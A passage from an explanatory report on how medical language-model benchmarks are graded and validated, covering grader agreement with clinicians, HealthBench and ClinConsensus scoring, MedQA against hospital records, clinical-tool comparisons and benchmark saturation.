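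Automated graders do much better when the question is concrete. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. Three AI judges voted on 95 conversations, and two clinicians marked the same ones. The panel's agreement with the clinicians on whether the model had given in was almost perfect, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

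Taking a majority vote among judges can remove random error, but it can also remove a correct minority view, as it did in that study. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that a model neither gave in nor properly refused in 7.4% of conversations, in line with the clinicians. The other two judges found no such conversations and outvoted it every time, so the panel's final figure was zero.

### Criteria for each conversation

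OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, gives its grader more concrete questions than MedHELM gives its jury. A group of 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. A criterion might be that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

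*Score for a conversation = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available*

The overall score is the average over all conversations. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at release, at 60%. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 scored 46% three months later. Both models are now more than a year old.

MedHELM describes HealthBench as single-turn (one message and one reply), while ClinConsensus, a later Chinese benchmark, lists it as multi-turn. Both descriptions are partly right. Many HealthBench conversations include earlier exchanges between the user and an assistant, but the model under test writes only the final reply and gets no answer if it asks a question. HealthBench is therefore a static test in the same sense as MedHELM.

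Some evidence suggests that yes-or-no criteria make marking more consistent. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews work by Lee and colleagues in which splitting broad marks into yes-or-no questions raised agreement among 12 AI judges by 0.45. But that figure is for raw agreement, which can be misleading because it includes agreement by chance. If two graders each ticked 90% of criteria at random, they would agree 82% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0. Jiang and colleagues also cite an audit of 21 AI judges by Norman and colleagues, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

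HealthBench checked its grader, GPT-4.1, with macro-F1, which is less sensitive to this problem. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria the reply met and one for criteria it missed. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.71 against physicians' decisions, and it did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairer comparison than MedHELM's. The researchers compared an automated grader with the majority view of three physicians on 1,296 decisions about replies from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They then compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreements. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.93, and the physicians' averaged 0.90. So automated graders can match doctors on specific criteria, even when the human baseline also uses a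 panel.

The grader did better than the physicians on five of the six kinds of criteria in that study. It scored lower only at spotting critical errors, with 0.91 to the physicians' 0.93. This gap is well within the margin of error, but a grader slightly worse at spotting critical errors may do more harm than one slightly worse at everything else.

### When a good score hides a dangerous omission

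Even a perfect grader can give a dangerous reply a high score if the rubric lets small merits make up for a serious omission. Suppose a woman asks what to give her 74-year-old mother for a mild headache. She mentions that her mother takes a blood thinner and fell and hit her head this morning. Blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding in the brain, so the mother needs to go to hospital even if she seems well.

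The table shows the marks that two invented replies get under an invented rubric in HealthBench's style. Reply A is warm and thorough, but it tells the daughter to keep an eye on her mother and never mentions going to hospital. Reply B is two plain sentences that tell the daughter to go to hospital now and not to give ibuprofen or aspirin.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
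| Says the mother should go to hospital today | 10 | No | Yes |
| Warns against ibuprofen and aspirin | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding in the brain | 6 | Yes | No |
| Asks which blood thinner she takes | 4 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests ways to prevent another fall | 3 | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges the daughter's worry | 2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests that it is safe to stay at home | −9 | Unclear | No |

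Reply A gets 25 of the 35 positive points available (71%), and Reply B gets 20 (57%). Reply A is the dangerous one, yet it scores higher even though the hospital criterion carries the most points.

The last criterion could reverse the order of the two replies, and it depends on a debatable judgement. If the grader marks "keep an eye on her" as implying that staying at home is safe, Reply A loses nine points and falls to 46%. If every criterion had equal weight, Reply A would win easily, with six of the seven desirable features against the other reply's three.

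Real models make omissions like this. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues that tested models on five deliberately difficult scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. Five hard scenarios can't establish how often this happens in ordinary use, but they show that an unweighted average can hide the most important failures.

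Jiang and colleagues propose capping a reply's total score if it misses a safety-critical item. Reply A, for example, could be capped at 30%. They have not yet built or tested such a rubric, and someone would still have to decide which items are critical in each case.

### Setting a minimum for each case

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, try to solve a related problem, that a model can build up a respectable average from scattered points without answering any case adequately. Their benchmark has 2,500 cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. A reply earns nothing unless it meets at least ten:

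*Credit for a case = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or 0 if the reply meets fewer than 10*

A reply that meets 9 criteria therefore gets 0, one that meets 10 gets 5%, and one that meets 20 gets 52%.

To choose the minimum, the team had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians mark the answers. The answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria, which the team rounded to ten. The median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have earned no credit.

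Language models did better by this measure. Two groups of physicians marked replies from 11 models on 250 cases and judged that they met 51% and 54% of the criteria, compared with 34% for the doctors' answers. The comparison is loose because the cases and markers were not identical. The models may have given better advice, but doctors also tend to write briefly and leave obvious steps unsaid, which loses marks on a 30-item checklist. Bedi and colleagues similarly criticise HealthBench, saying its criteria favour exhaustive and cautious replies.

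Zheng and colleagues emphasise that models score much lower with the minimum than without it. GPT-5.2, the best of the 11, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under the new rule. Most of this gap comes from the formula. If every GPT-5.2 reply had met exactly the model's average of 15.6 criteria, all would have comfortably cleared the minimum, but the score would still have been about 32%. The scores are also low partly because the team dropped cases on which earlier models had met more than half the criteria.

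The models met 60% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and standard safety disclaimers, but only 39% of those specific to the patient's case. In 160 cases, no model reached 10%. In one of these, a cancer patient on immunotherapy had suspected lung inflammation from the treatment, and every model left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing it.

Reply A would still pass the minimum, however. Zheng and colleagues give all 30 criteria equal weight, so a reply can reach ten without meeting the one that keeps the patient safe. They acknowledge this and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

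ClinConsensus also shows that an automated grader can agree well with physicians and still give lower marks. Two groups of physicians judged whether replies met the criteria, each making the same set of 82,500 decisions, and agreement between them averaged a macro-F1 of 0.77. The main automated grader, GPT-5.1, averaged 0.76 against the two groups, yet it marked only 37% of the criteria as met, 14 to 17 percentage points below the physicians' figures. A smaller model trained on physicians' marks agreed with them better, at 0.83. The two automated graders shared four of their top five models, so the choice of grader affected the ranking less than it affected the scores.

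### What disagreement between clinicians means for a score

In 2026 a group led by Beijing Friendship Hospital had doctors and AI judges mark five models on real cases from seven hospital departments. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, all of them old by then. More than 400 doctors scored the replies without knowing which model had written them. According to *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成* (北京日报, Beijing Daily, 2026), the AI judges and the doctors chose different winners. Senior and junior doctors also differed in their ratings, as did doctors from different regions.

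Li Jian, a radiologist on the research team, attributes the split between doctors and AI judges to the judges' reliance on a standard answer. In Li's example of a patient with chest pain, a cardiologist first thinks of coronary disease, a lung specialist thinks of a clot in the lung, and an emergency doctor immediately orders an ECG to rule out a heart attack. Each response makes sense in its own department. This explanation is plausible, but the newspaper doesn't report the scores, and if the top two models were nearly level, the doctors and AI judges could have picked different winners by chance.

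Physicians disagree even when they only have to compare two answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared answers to questions that doctors had asked at work. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion.

Some of this disagreement is random error, which averaging the marks of more clinicians would reduce. If clinicians' marks correlate at 0.27, as they roughly appear to in MedHELM's data, about 11 clinicians would have to mark a reply for their average to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for tests. Averaging over many replies also reduces random error, so a model's mean score over 1,000 notes can be quite stable even if the mark for each note is not.

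The rest of the disagreement reflects real differences over what a good answer is, and averaging doesn't settle those. If half the clinicians want a short note and half want a complete one, a note with a middling average score may please neither group. A hospital would learn more from separate marks for brevity and completeness, or from having its own clinicians mark a sample.

Automated graders also tend to give verdicts where human markers would report uncertainty. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) let physicians and nine AI graders decline to give a verdict. Physicians declined more often on questions they found hard. Seven of the nine AI graders declined in about 0.5% of cases or fewer, and two of the strongest never did. A suite that relies on such graders will report definite scores even for replies that doctors would decline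 to judge.

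## Do the tasks resemble clinical work, and do scores carry over to real records?

Even a perfectly marked test is of little use if its items barely resemble clinical work. Exam questions are clearly different from work on a ward. For newer benchmarks, which use real questions and real records, it is harder to tell how far scores carry over to practice.

### What the benchmarks contain

Few published evaluations use data from real patients. The *JAMA* review that helped prompt MedHELM, *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), put the share at 5%. It came out that January, before MedHELM or HealthBench, so the share may have changed. Bedi and colleagues point out in their MedHELM paper that real records contain ambiguities, inconsistencies and shorthand that invented cases lack. Hospitals also want help with tasks that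 exams don't test, such as billing codes, discharge instructions and letters asking insurers to approve a treatment.

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 health questions from six public benchmarks, which did not include MedHELM. The questions came from web searches, an online forum where doctors reply, HealthBench, and two sets of prompts about sleep and fitness data from wearable devices. The researchers, who all work for Apple, removed 1,327 questions that seemed to come from health professionals, so their results concern what the public asks.

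GPT-5.2 labelled most of the questions on 16 features, such as the age group of the person, the condition and the purpose of the question. Simple rules labelled the wearable-device prompts. As a check, Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the HealthBench questions too, and the two models agreed 90% of the time (a kappa of 0.77). Two doctors then reviewed a sample of 80 questions and found 97% of the labels reasonable. That is a lenient standard, but the labels only have to be roughly right to reveal gaps as large as these:

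| Purpose | Share of benchmark questions | Share of visits to US doctors' offices |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Patients increasingly ask chatbots to explain their test results, but only 5.2% of the benchmark questions included laboratory results, and 110 (0.6%) contained text copied from a medical record. Malaria came up 39 times and tuberculosis 25 times. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, only nine of them from HealthBench or the wearable-device sets. Most of the rest were forum posts, so the benchmarks hardly test how a chatbot handles a conversation with someone in crisis.

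Doctor visits are an imperfect comparison, because people may ask a chatbot about different problems than they take to a doctor. Someone with diabetes has to see a doctor for a prescription but might ask a chatbot about a rash. The wearable-device prompts also distort the shares, since the benchmark's makers expanded 857 invented cases into 3,271 prompts. Without those prompts, chronic disease would rise from 5.5% to 6.7% of questions, which is still very low.

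The figures on age are weaker evidence because the labels relied on clues in the question. Only 4.6% of questions were labeled as being about someone over 65, but an 80-year-old who asked about heartburn without giving an age would probably have counted as a standard adult.

Rajkomar and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from these benchmarks whether models do worse on the missing topics. They want developers to publish a profile of the questions in each benchmark, much as researchers report who took part in a drug trial. This would take little work, since software can do most of the labelling.

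### Testing a benchmark as psychologists test a questionnaire

A benchmark with the right mix of topics can still produce scores that mean little in practice. To check whether the scores are meaningful, researchers have to compare them with something outside the benchmark. Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should do this before using a benchmark to rank models, and that psychology already has the methods for it.

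In their analogy, the model is the person taking the test, the dataset is the questionnaire, and an ability such as diagnostic reasoning is a condition such as depression. Their main example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. Psychologists have compared its scores with the results of diagnostic interviews and checked whether its question on suicide predicts later attempts. They have also compared its contents with the official criteria for depression. A 1982 study found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine criteria well and two partially, and left out agitation.

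Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check medical benchmarks against their own records. Each hospital would test models on a public benchmark and on its records, then publish how closely the two sets of results matched. The records would stay within the hospital. A leaderboard would rank the benchmarks, and developers could choose those whose results had matched well in hospitals like the ones they hoped to sell to.

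Most researchers can't get access to hospital records, so a benchmark whose scores match results on those records would be useful to them, even if a hospital that has run its own tests doesn't need it. But the match has to hold for models the hospital hasn't tested. A benchmark that ranked the models of 2024 correctly might fail on those of 2026, so hospitals would have to keep repeating the comparison.

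### MedQA against hospital records

To show that such a check is feasible, Alaa and colleagues tried it on MedQA with records from a large academic medical centre. They matched exam questions to patients in three steps:

1. They took the correct answer to each question and classified it as a drug or a diagnosis.
2. They looked up its code in a standard medical vocabulary (RxNorm for drugs, SNOMED for diagnoses).
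3. They searched for ten doctors' progress notes that mentioned the drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", the part of a note where the doctor records conclusions and next steps.

For the question about the man with painful urination, this would mean finding ten patients whose plan mentioned chlamydia. A model then had to reach the doctor's decision from the patient's note, without a list of options.

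The researchers report results for GPT-4, Llama 3 and five medical models from a public leaderboard, all of them long out of date. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last follows from the other three:

*Accuracy when the exam answer was wrong = (accuracy on all patients − MedQA score × accuracy when the exam answer was right) ÷ (1 − MedQA score)*

| Model | MedQA | All matched patients | Patients matched to questions it got right | Patients matched to questions it got wrong |
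|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on the MedQA exam, and the ranking changed. Llama 3 rose from sixth on MedQA to first on the hospital cases, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two sets of scores modest, but the rank correlation in their figures is about zero, so a model's rank on one test did not predict its rank on the other. GPT-4 often failed to answer when given real notes, which may explain much of its drop, but leaving it out raises the rank correlation only to about 0.1.

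The researchers also asked whether a right answer on the exam predicts a right answer for similar patients. They concluded that it does not predict much, because the third column was little better than the second. But the second column includes the patients in the third, which hides some of the difference, so comparing the last two columns is fairer. PMY MedLlama was right for 45% of the patients matched to questions it had answered correctly and only 9% of the others. Most of the other models also show a clear gap, but GPT-4 hardly does.

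So a right answer on MedQA was some evidence that a model could handle the same topic in a real note, even though all but one of the models still got more than half of those patients wrong. The overall MedQA score did not help in choosing between models. The last column is approximate because it uses rounded figures and assumes that each question had the same number of patients. Some of the gap may also exist because common conditions are easier in both exams and notes.

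A second experiment compared the contents of MedQA with the notes. Software extracted the medical concepts from each, and the researchers sorted the questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation, such as making a diagnosis or weighing a drug's side effects. MedQA covered a range of these but had too many questions on diagnosis and too few on treatment. The real notes also contained far more concepts than the vignettes. The researchers suspect that this extra material distracts the models. That would fit the drop in accuracy, but they did not test it, for instance by removing the irrelevant material from the notes.

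Alaa and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept, and the results don't support much more than that, because they come from one hospital and seven models. Some of the drop in accuracy is probably due to the format, since MedQA scores also fell when the researchers gave the models more answer options.

The matching is also crude, as the researchers partly concede. Two patients can have the same diagnosis for very different reasons. For example, a woman with no symptoms whose routine screening test came back positive would match the question about the man with painful urination, although her diagnosis requires different reasoning. A plan also often lists several diagnoses and drugs, and a model that named another item on the list would presumably have been marked wrong.

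### How far MedHELM solves the problem

MedHELM addresses part of this criticism, since most of its new benchmarks draw on health records and many of its tasks are routine work. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that it uses real data and tasks but argue that its design choices also need to be validated.

In MedHELM, someone has already picked the question and the text the model reads. In HospiceReferral, for example, the question about hospice care comes with the note. A doctor has to notice that something needs deciding and then find the relevant passages in a record that may hold hundreds of notes. On a busy ward, the bigger problem may be that nobody thinks to ask about hospice care. A high score is evidence that a model can judge such a note, but it doesn't show whether the model would pick out the right patient from a list of thirty.

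MedHELM's reliance on Stanford's data is another limitation, because hospitals have their own templates, abbreviations and referral rules. For example, whether a patient qualifies for a particular clinic depends on that clinic's criteria, so a hospital with different criteria would need different gold answers. Models might well rank in the same order at another hospital, which could check by comparing MedHELM's rankings with results on its own records.

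The gold answers raise a harder problem, because some of them record what a clinician did, such as ordering a blood test at the one-year-old's check-up. Clinicians forget things, follow habits and work around shortages, so a model can lose marks for suggesting something better or gain them for having picked up the same habits. Others record what happened next, such as whether the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. These are facts, but they may depend on things missing from the record, like whether anyone was at home to help.

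Exam questions have definite answers because the writer invents the patient to fit them. Questions based on real records lose some of that certainty. Developers could have several doctors agree on the best answer for each real case, which would keep the realism but cost far more.

### Clinical tools and general models on three tests

A study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 tested each of five systems on exam questions, HealthBench and real questions from clinicians. Two of the systems, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, were products for clinicians. The other three were general models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced all three.

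The researchers used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench. The third test used 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had typed into its in-house version of GPT during their work. The *Peer Review File* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) describes how 12 clinicians, three per reply, marked the replies from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The clinicians also marked Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

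The scores for the first two tests come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
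| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

MedQA and the real queries rank the five main systems in the same order, and HealthBench only swaps the top two. This appears to be good evidence that an exam can predict how systems do on real questions, contrary to what Alaa and colleagues found.

The rankings agree only in placing the three general models above the two clinical tools, which would happen one time in ten if the five systems were ordered at random. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by 0.6 percentage points, or three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. On the clinicians' queries, the only significant differences were between the three general models and the other systems. The large gap on HealthBench also could not be predicted from the MedQA scores.

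The reviewers objected strongly to the first version of the paper, in which no humans graded the answers. One pointed out that OpenAI had built one of the systems under test, the model that did the grading, and HealthBench itself. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a panel of three models and added the test with clinicians' queries. The reviewer replied that the panel was made up of the same three general models that were being tested. The researchers then agreed to treat the clinicians' grades as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

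The reviewer also objected that the conditions were unequal. The researchers reached the general models through a programming interface, but they typed questions into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions or length limits may have affected the replies. They answered that the clinical tools offer no other access. They also explained that they had put the MedQA and HealthBench questions to some of the clinical tools between September and November 2025, but had tested the general models in February 2026. The test with real queries does not have this time gap, and it avoids contamination because the queries had never been public.

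The clinicians' marks are the best evidence in the study, although the clinicians often differed on individual replies. Agreement on single marks was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect, but most disagreements were by one point, and all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall. OpenEvidence got its lowest mark, 2.84, for clarity, and 13 of the 18 written complaints about disorganised replies were about it. The clinicians found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or made-up facts.

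UpToDate's low average may be largely due to refusals. It declined to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. If the clinicians gave each refusal the lowest mark of 1, its other replies averaged about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. If they gave each refusal a 2, the others averaged about 3.4. Refusing one question in five is inconvenient, but a hospital might prefer such a tool to one that always answers, and one can't tell from a single average which is better.

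### The opposite result

Both companies rejected the findings. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had earlier asked for access to its system for their own tool. The researchers stand by the study and say they made the required disclosures. UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the test because the researchers had released only a sample of the 100 queries.

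Soon afterwards, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* reached the opposite conclusion. It used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence to compare that system with Gemini 3.1 Pro and two newer general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A total of 149 doctors read pairs of anonymous replies to questions from their own specialty and chose the better one. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, this was +25 percentage points for OpenEvidence, about −2 for Claude and Gemini, and −21 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness and both measures of its sources.

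This study has its own weaknesses. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the surveys and, as Spichak reports, paid the doctors, although none of the researchers work for the company. About half of the doctors had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among doctors without accounts, but by less. Doctors also tended to rate longer replies as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter reply in 83% of its comparisons.

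In each study, the questions came from people who already used one kind of system, and that kind of system won. Doctors may learn what a tool does well and ask it those things, so their questions can favour that tool. But the source of the questions can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also won on the 187 HealthBench questions in the second study, by 14 points for accuracy. In the first study, it had trailed every general model on HealthBench.

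On HealthBench, the two studies therefore differed mainly in how the replies were judged and which versions of the systems wrote them. The first used AI graders to check replies against HealthBench's rubrics, while the second had specialists choose between two replies. The use of AI graders may not matter much in itself. When the second study gave its pairs to three AI judges, they generally agreed with the specialists on the best system, though they often disagreed on the order of the rest. The rubrics may matter more if, as MedHELM's designers believe, they favour exhaustive replies. Nobody has yet marked the same replies from these systems both ways to find out.

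Both studies used real clinical questions and practising doctors but ranked different products first, so "real clinical questions" is not a single standard. A hospital choosing between these products would do better to collect questions from its own staff, including those who use no AI tool, and have its own specialists compare the replies.

### How common the faults are

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 56 medical benchmarks to see how common such problems are. They wrote a checklist, MedCheck, with 46 criteria covering a benchmark from its design to its upkeep. A language model read each benchmark's documents and proposed a score of 0 (not met), 1 (partly met) or 2 (fully met) for each criterion. Three language-technology researchers with experience of clinical data then corrected the scores and settled disagreements by discussion.

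| Finding | Share of the 56 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scenarios are highly realistic | 38% |
| Developers make a convincing case that the items cover the field | 54% |
| Data are not diverse or representative enough | 66% |
| No clear data audit or expert review | 55% |
| No measures against contamination | 88% |
| No test of whether small changes to the input alter the answer | 89% |
| No test of whether the model can express uncertainty | 91% |

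Chen and colleagues say benchmarks use exam questions because they are much easier to obtain than clinical data. They also found that 80% of the benchmarks had no clear plan for maintenance. This is a particular problem in medicine, where an answer marked correct can become wrong when a guideline changes.

The exact percentages depend on judgement. The scorers worked only from public documents, so a developer who checked the data carefully but never wrote about it would score badly. Some criteria also matter more than others. Half of the benchmarks did not follow a formal coding standard such as SNOMED, but a test of how well a model explains a diagnosis to a patient hardly needs one. The largest gaps are hard to dismiss, because developers who tested uncertainty or altered inputs would normally say so in the benchmark's published description.

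One of MedCheck's 46 criteria is whether a benchmark's scores correlate with real clinical performance, which Alaa and colleagues tried to determine for MedQA. Because it is only one criterion, a benchmark could do very well on the checklist even if no one had compared its scores with results on real patients.

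## What can scores still show when models near the maximum?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MedQA is saturated. Nine models had scored between 96.0% and 96.5% by April 2026 in the final ranking in *MedQA*, published by Vals AI, a company that tests language models. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, was still first, just ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases.

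Whether MedQA is saturated depends on which models are being compared. Only 13 of the 95 models in that ranking scored above 95%. GPT-4o mini scored 72%, and the smallest version of Llama 3.1 scored 63%. MedQA can therefore still show that a small model, of the kind a hospital might run on its own computers, has much less medical knowledge than a large one, but it doesn't help in choosing between the top models.

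### How small a gap can a benchmark detect?

Suppose model A answers 96% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 95%. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how large this chance variation typically is:

*Standard error of a score = √(share right × share wrong ÷ number of questions)*

This gives standard errors of 0.62 percentage points for A and 0.69 for B. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.62² + 0.69²), or about 0.93 points. The true gap could plausibly be from 2.8 points in A's favour to 0.8 points in B's. The benchmark would need about 3,300 questions for a one-point gap to be statistically significant by the usual test.

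In practice, models tend to find many of the same questions hard, which allows a sharper comparison. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better, so only the others count:

*Standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n*

Here b is the number of questions that only A gets right, c is the number that only B gets right, and n is the total. The table shows three ways the same two scores could arise.

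| Both wrong | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the difference | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (independent errors) | 48 | 38 | 0.93 points | 1.1 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 0.71 points | 1.4 |
| 35 | 15 | 5 | 0.45 points | 2.2 |

In the last row, the gap is more than twice its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. A leaderboard would show 96% and 95% in all three cases, so telling the cases apart requires item-level data, a record of each model's answer to each question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* publishes such records for 270 benchmarks, including several from MedHELM.

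Even a statistically significant gap between models' scores may have little to do with medicine. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 public benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested whether shuffling the answer options affected scores. On one small benchmark, Grok 4's scores varied by 11 points between shuffled runs but by only 2 points when the order stayed the same. Much smaller effects could change the order of the top models on MedQA.

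### When the gold answers are wrong

Wrong gold answers limit the score that a fully correct model can reach. If 3% of a benchmark's gold answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%. To score higher, it would have to match some of the wrong gold answers, which is easiest if it has seen them before. When scores are already close to this limit, a further rise can therefore be a sign that the model has seen the test's answers, rather than that it has become more competent.

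Such faults are easy to introduce. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of turning published case reports into exam questions. Only 92.5% of the questions written by physicians passed a check by physicians. Some of the failures would have been questions that nobody could answer from the information given, so the share with wrong gold answers was probably below 7.5%. MedQA's questions come from a different source, but a fault rate of 3% or 4% would not be surprising and could explain why so many models have stopped at about 96%.

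Automated graders can partly compensate for poor reference answers. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer models had enough medical knowledge to correct such answers when marking free text. They call this both a benefit and an issue, presumably because the mark then depends on the grader's judgment.

### Where models still differ

Saturation differs even between MedQA and Medbullets, which both consist of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exams. The table combines the labels that Stanford AIMS Lab gives MedQA, Medbullets and EHRSQL with the labels from its *MedHELM MedHallu*, *MedHELM RaceBasedMed*, *MedHELM MedMCQA*, *MedHELM PubMedQA* and *MedHELM MEDEC*. All have results for the same 13 models.

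| Benchmark | What the model does | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Answers US licensing exam questions | Yes |
| MedHallu | Decides whether an answer is factual or made up | Yes |
| RaceBasedMed | Detects harmful race-based reasoning in an answer | Yes |
| Medbullets | Answers questions in the style of the later US licensing exams | No |
| MedMCQA | Answers Indian medical entrance exam questions | No |
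| PubMedQA | Answers yes, no or maybe from research abstracts | No |
| MEDEC | Decides whether a note contains an error | No |
| EHRSQL | Turns questions into database queries | No |

Two of the three saturated benchmarks, MedHallu and RaceBasedMed, test safety. Because the leading models all score near the maximum on them, a hospital can't use these scores to tell which of those models is safest.

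A benchmark can also stop being informative well below 100% if some of its gold answers are debatable. In PubMedQA, whether an abstract supports "yes" or only "maybe" is often debatable, so some errors may be reasonable disagreements with the gold answer. Warner and colleagues found that when OpenAI's gpt-oss models reasoned for longer, scores rose on almost every benchmark, and PubMedQA was one of two exceptions. This is consistent with debatable gold answers, but they did not check whether those were the reason.

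Difficulty varies widely across the benchmarks in the suite. The study tested 61 models in 71 configurations, with some models tested several times using different amounts of reasoning. Average scores ranged from 83% on PubHealthBench, which tests public health knowledge, to 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. The average on MedQA was only 78% because many of the models were small. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, have since been replaced, so current models may do much better on MedXpertQA.

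More recent results come from two other Vals AI benchmarks. In *MedScribe*, the model writes a visit note from the transcript of a doctor-patient conversation, and another model grades the note against a rubric. In *MedCode*, the model reads the records of a hospital stay and lists the diagnosis codes needed for billing. Two professional coders had independently coded each of the 2,755 patients' records and then settled their differences.

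| Model | Note writing, October 2026 | Diagnosis coding, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.4% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.3% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.1% | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 58.8% |

The top four models for note writing are within half a point of one another, but their coding scores differ by up to 14 points. With this many patients, the standard error of a coding score is at most about one point, so chance can't explain a 14-point difference. Claude Opus 5 had the best coding score of all 109 models, but its successor, Opus 5.5, came 19th. A hospital that looked only at note-writing scores would not see these differences.

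Vals AI explains the gap between the two tasks by saying that note writing involves summarising and organising, which language models do well. In coding, most errors were diagnoses that the model left out. Even the best models did poorly when they only had to name the right broad category. But a low coding score is weak evidence of poor clinical ability, because coding has its own detailed rules and doctors can treat patients well without knowing them.

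Marking errors may leave little room for the note-writing scores to rise. In a check of 180 marking decisions on three samples, the grader agreed with the majority of human reviewers 80.5% of the time. Its overall pass rates were close to those from trained medical scribes, so its errors may roughly cancel out. But some of the 9% that the best models lose could easily be due to marking errors.

The transcripts are also tidier than real visits. Vals AI generated them from real notes, so the conversations tend to contain the information needed to write the note. In the published example, the doctor says nearly every finding aloud, including normal eardrums and clear lungs. Medical scribes and a physician assistant could not tell the generated transcripts from real ones, but a model in a clinic also has to cope with poor sound and findings that nobody mentions.

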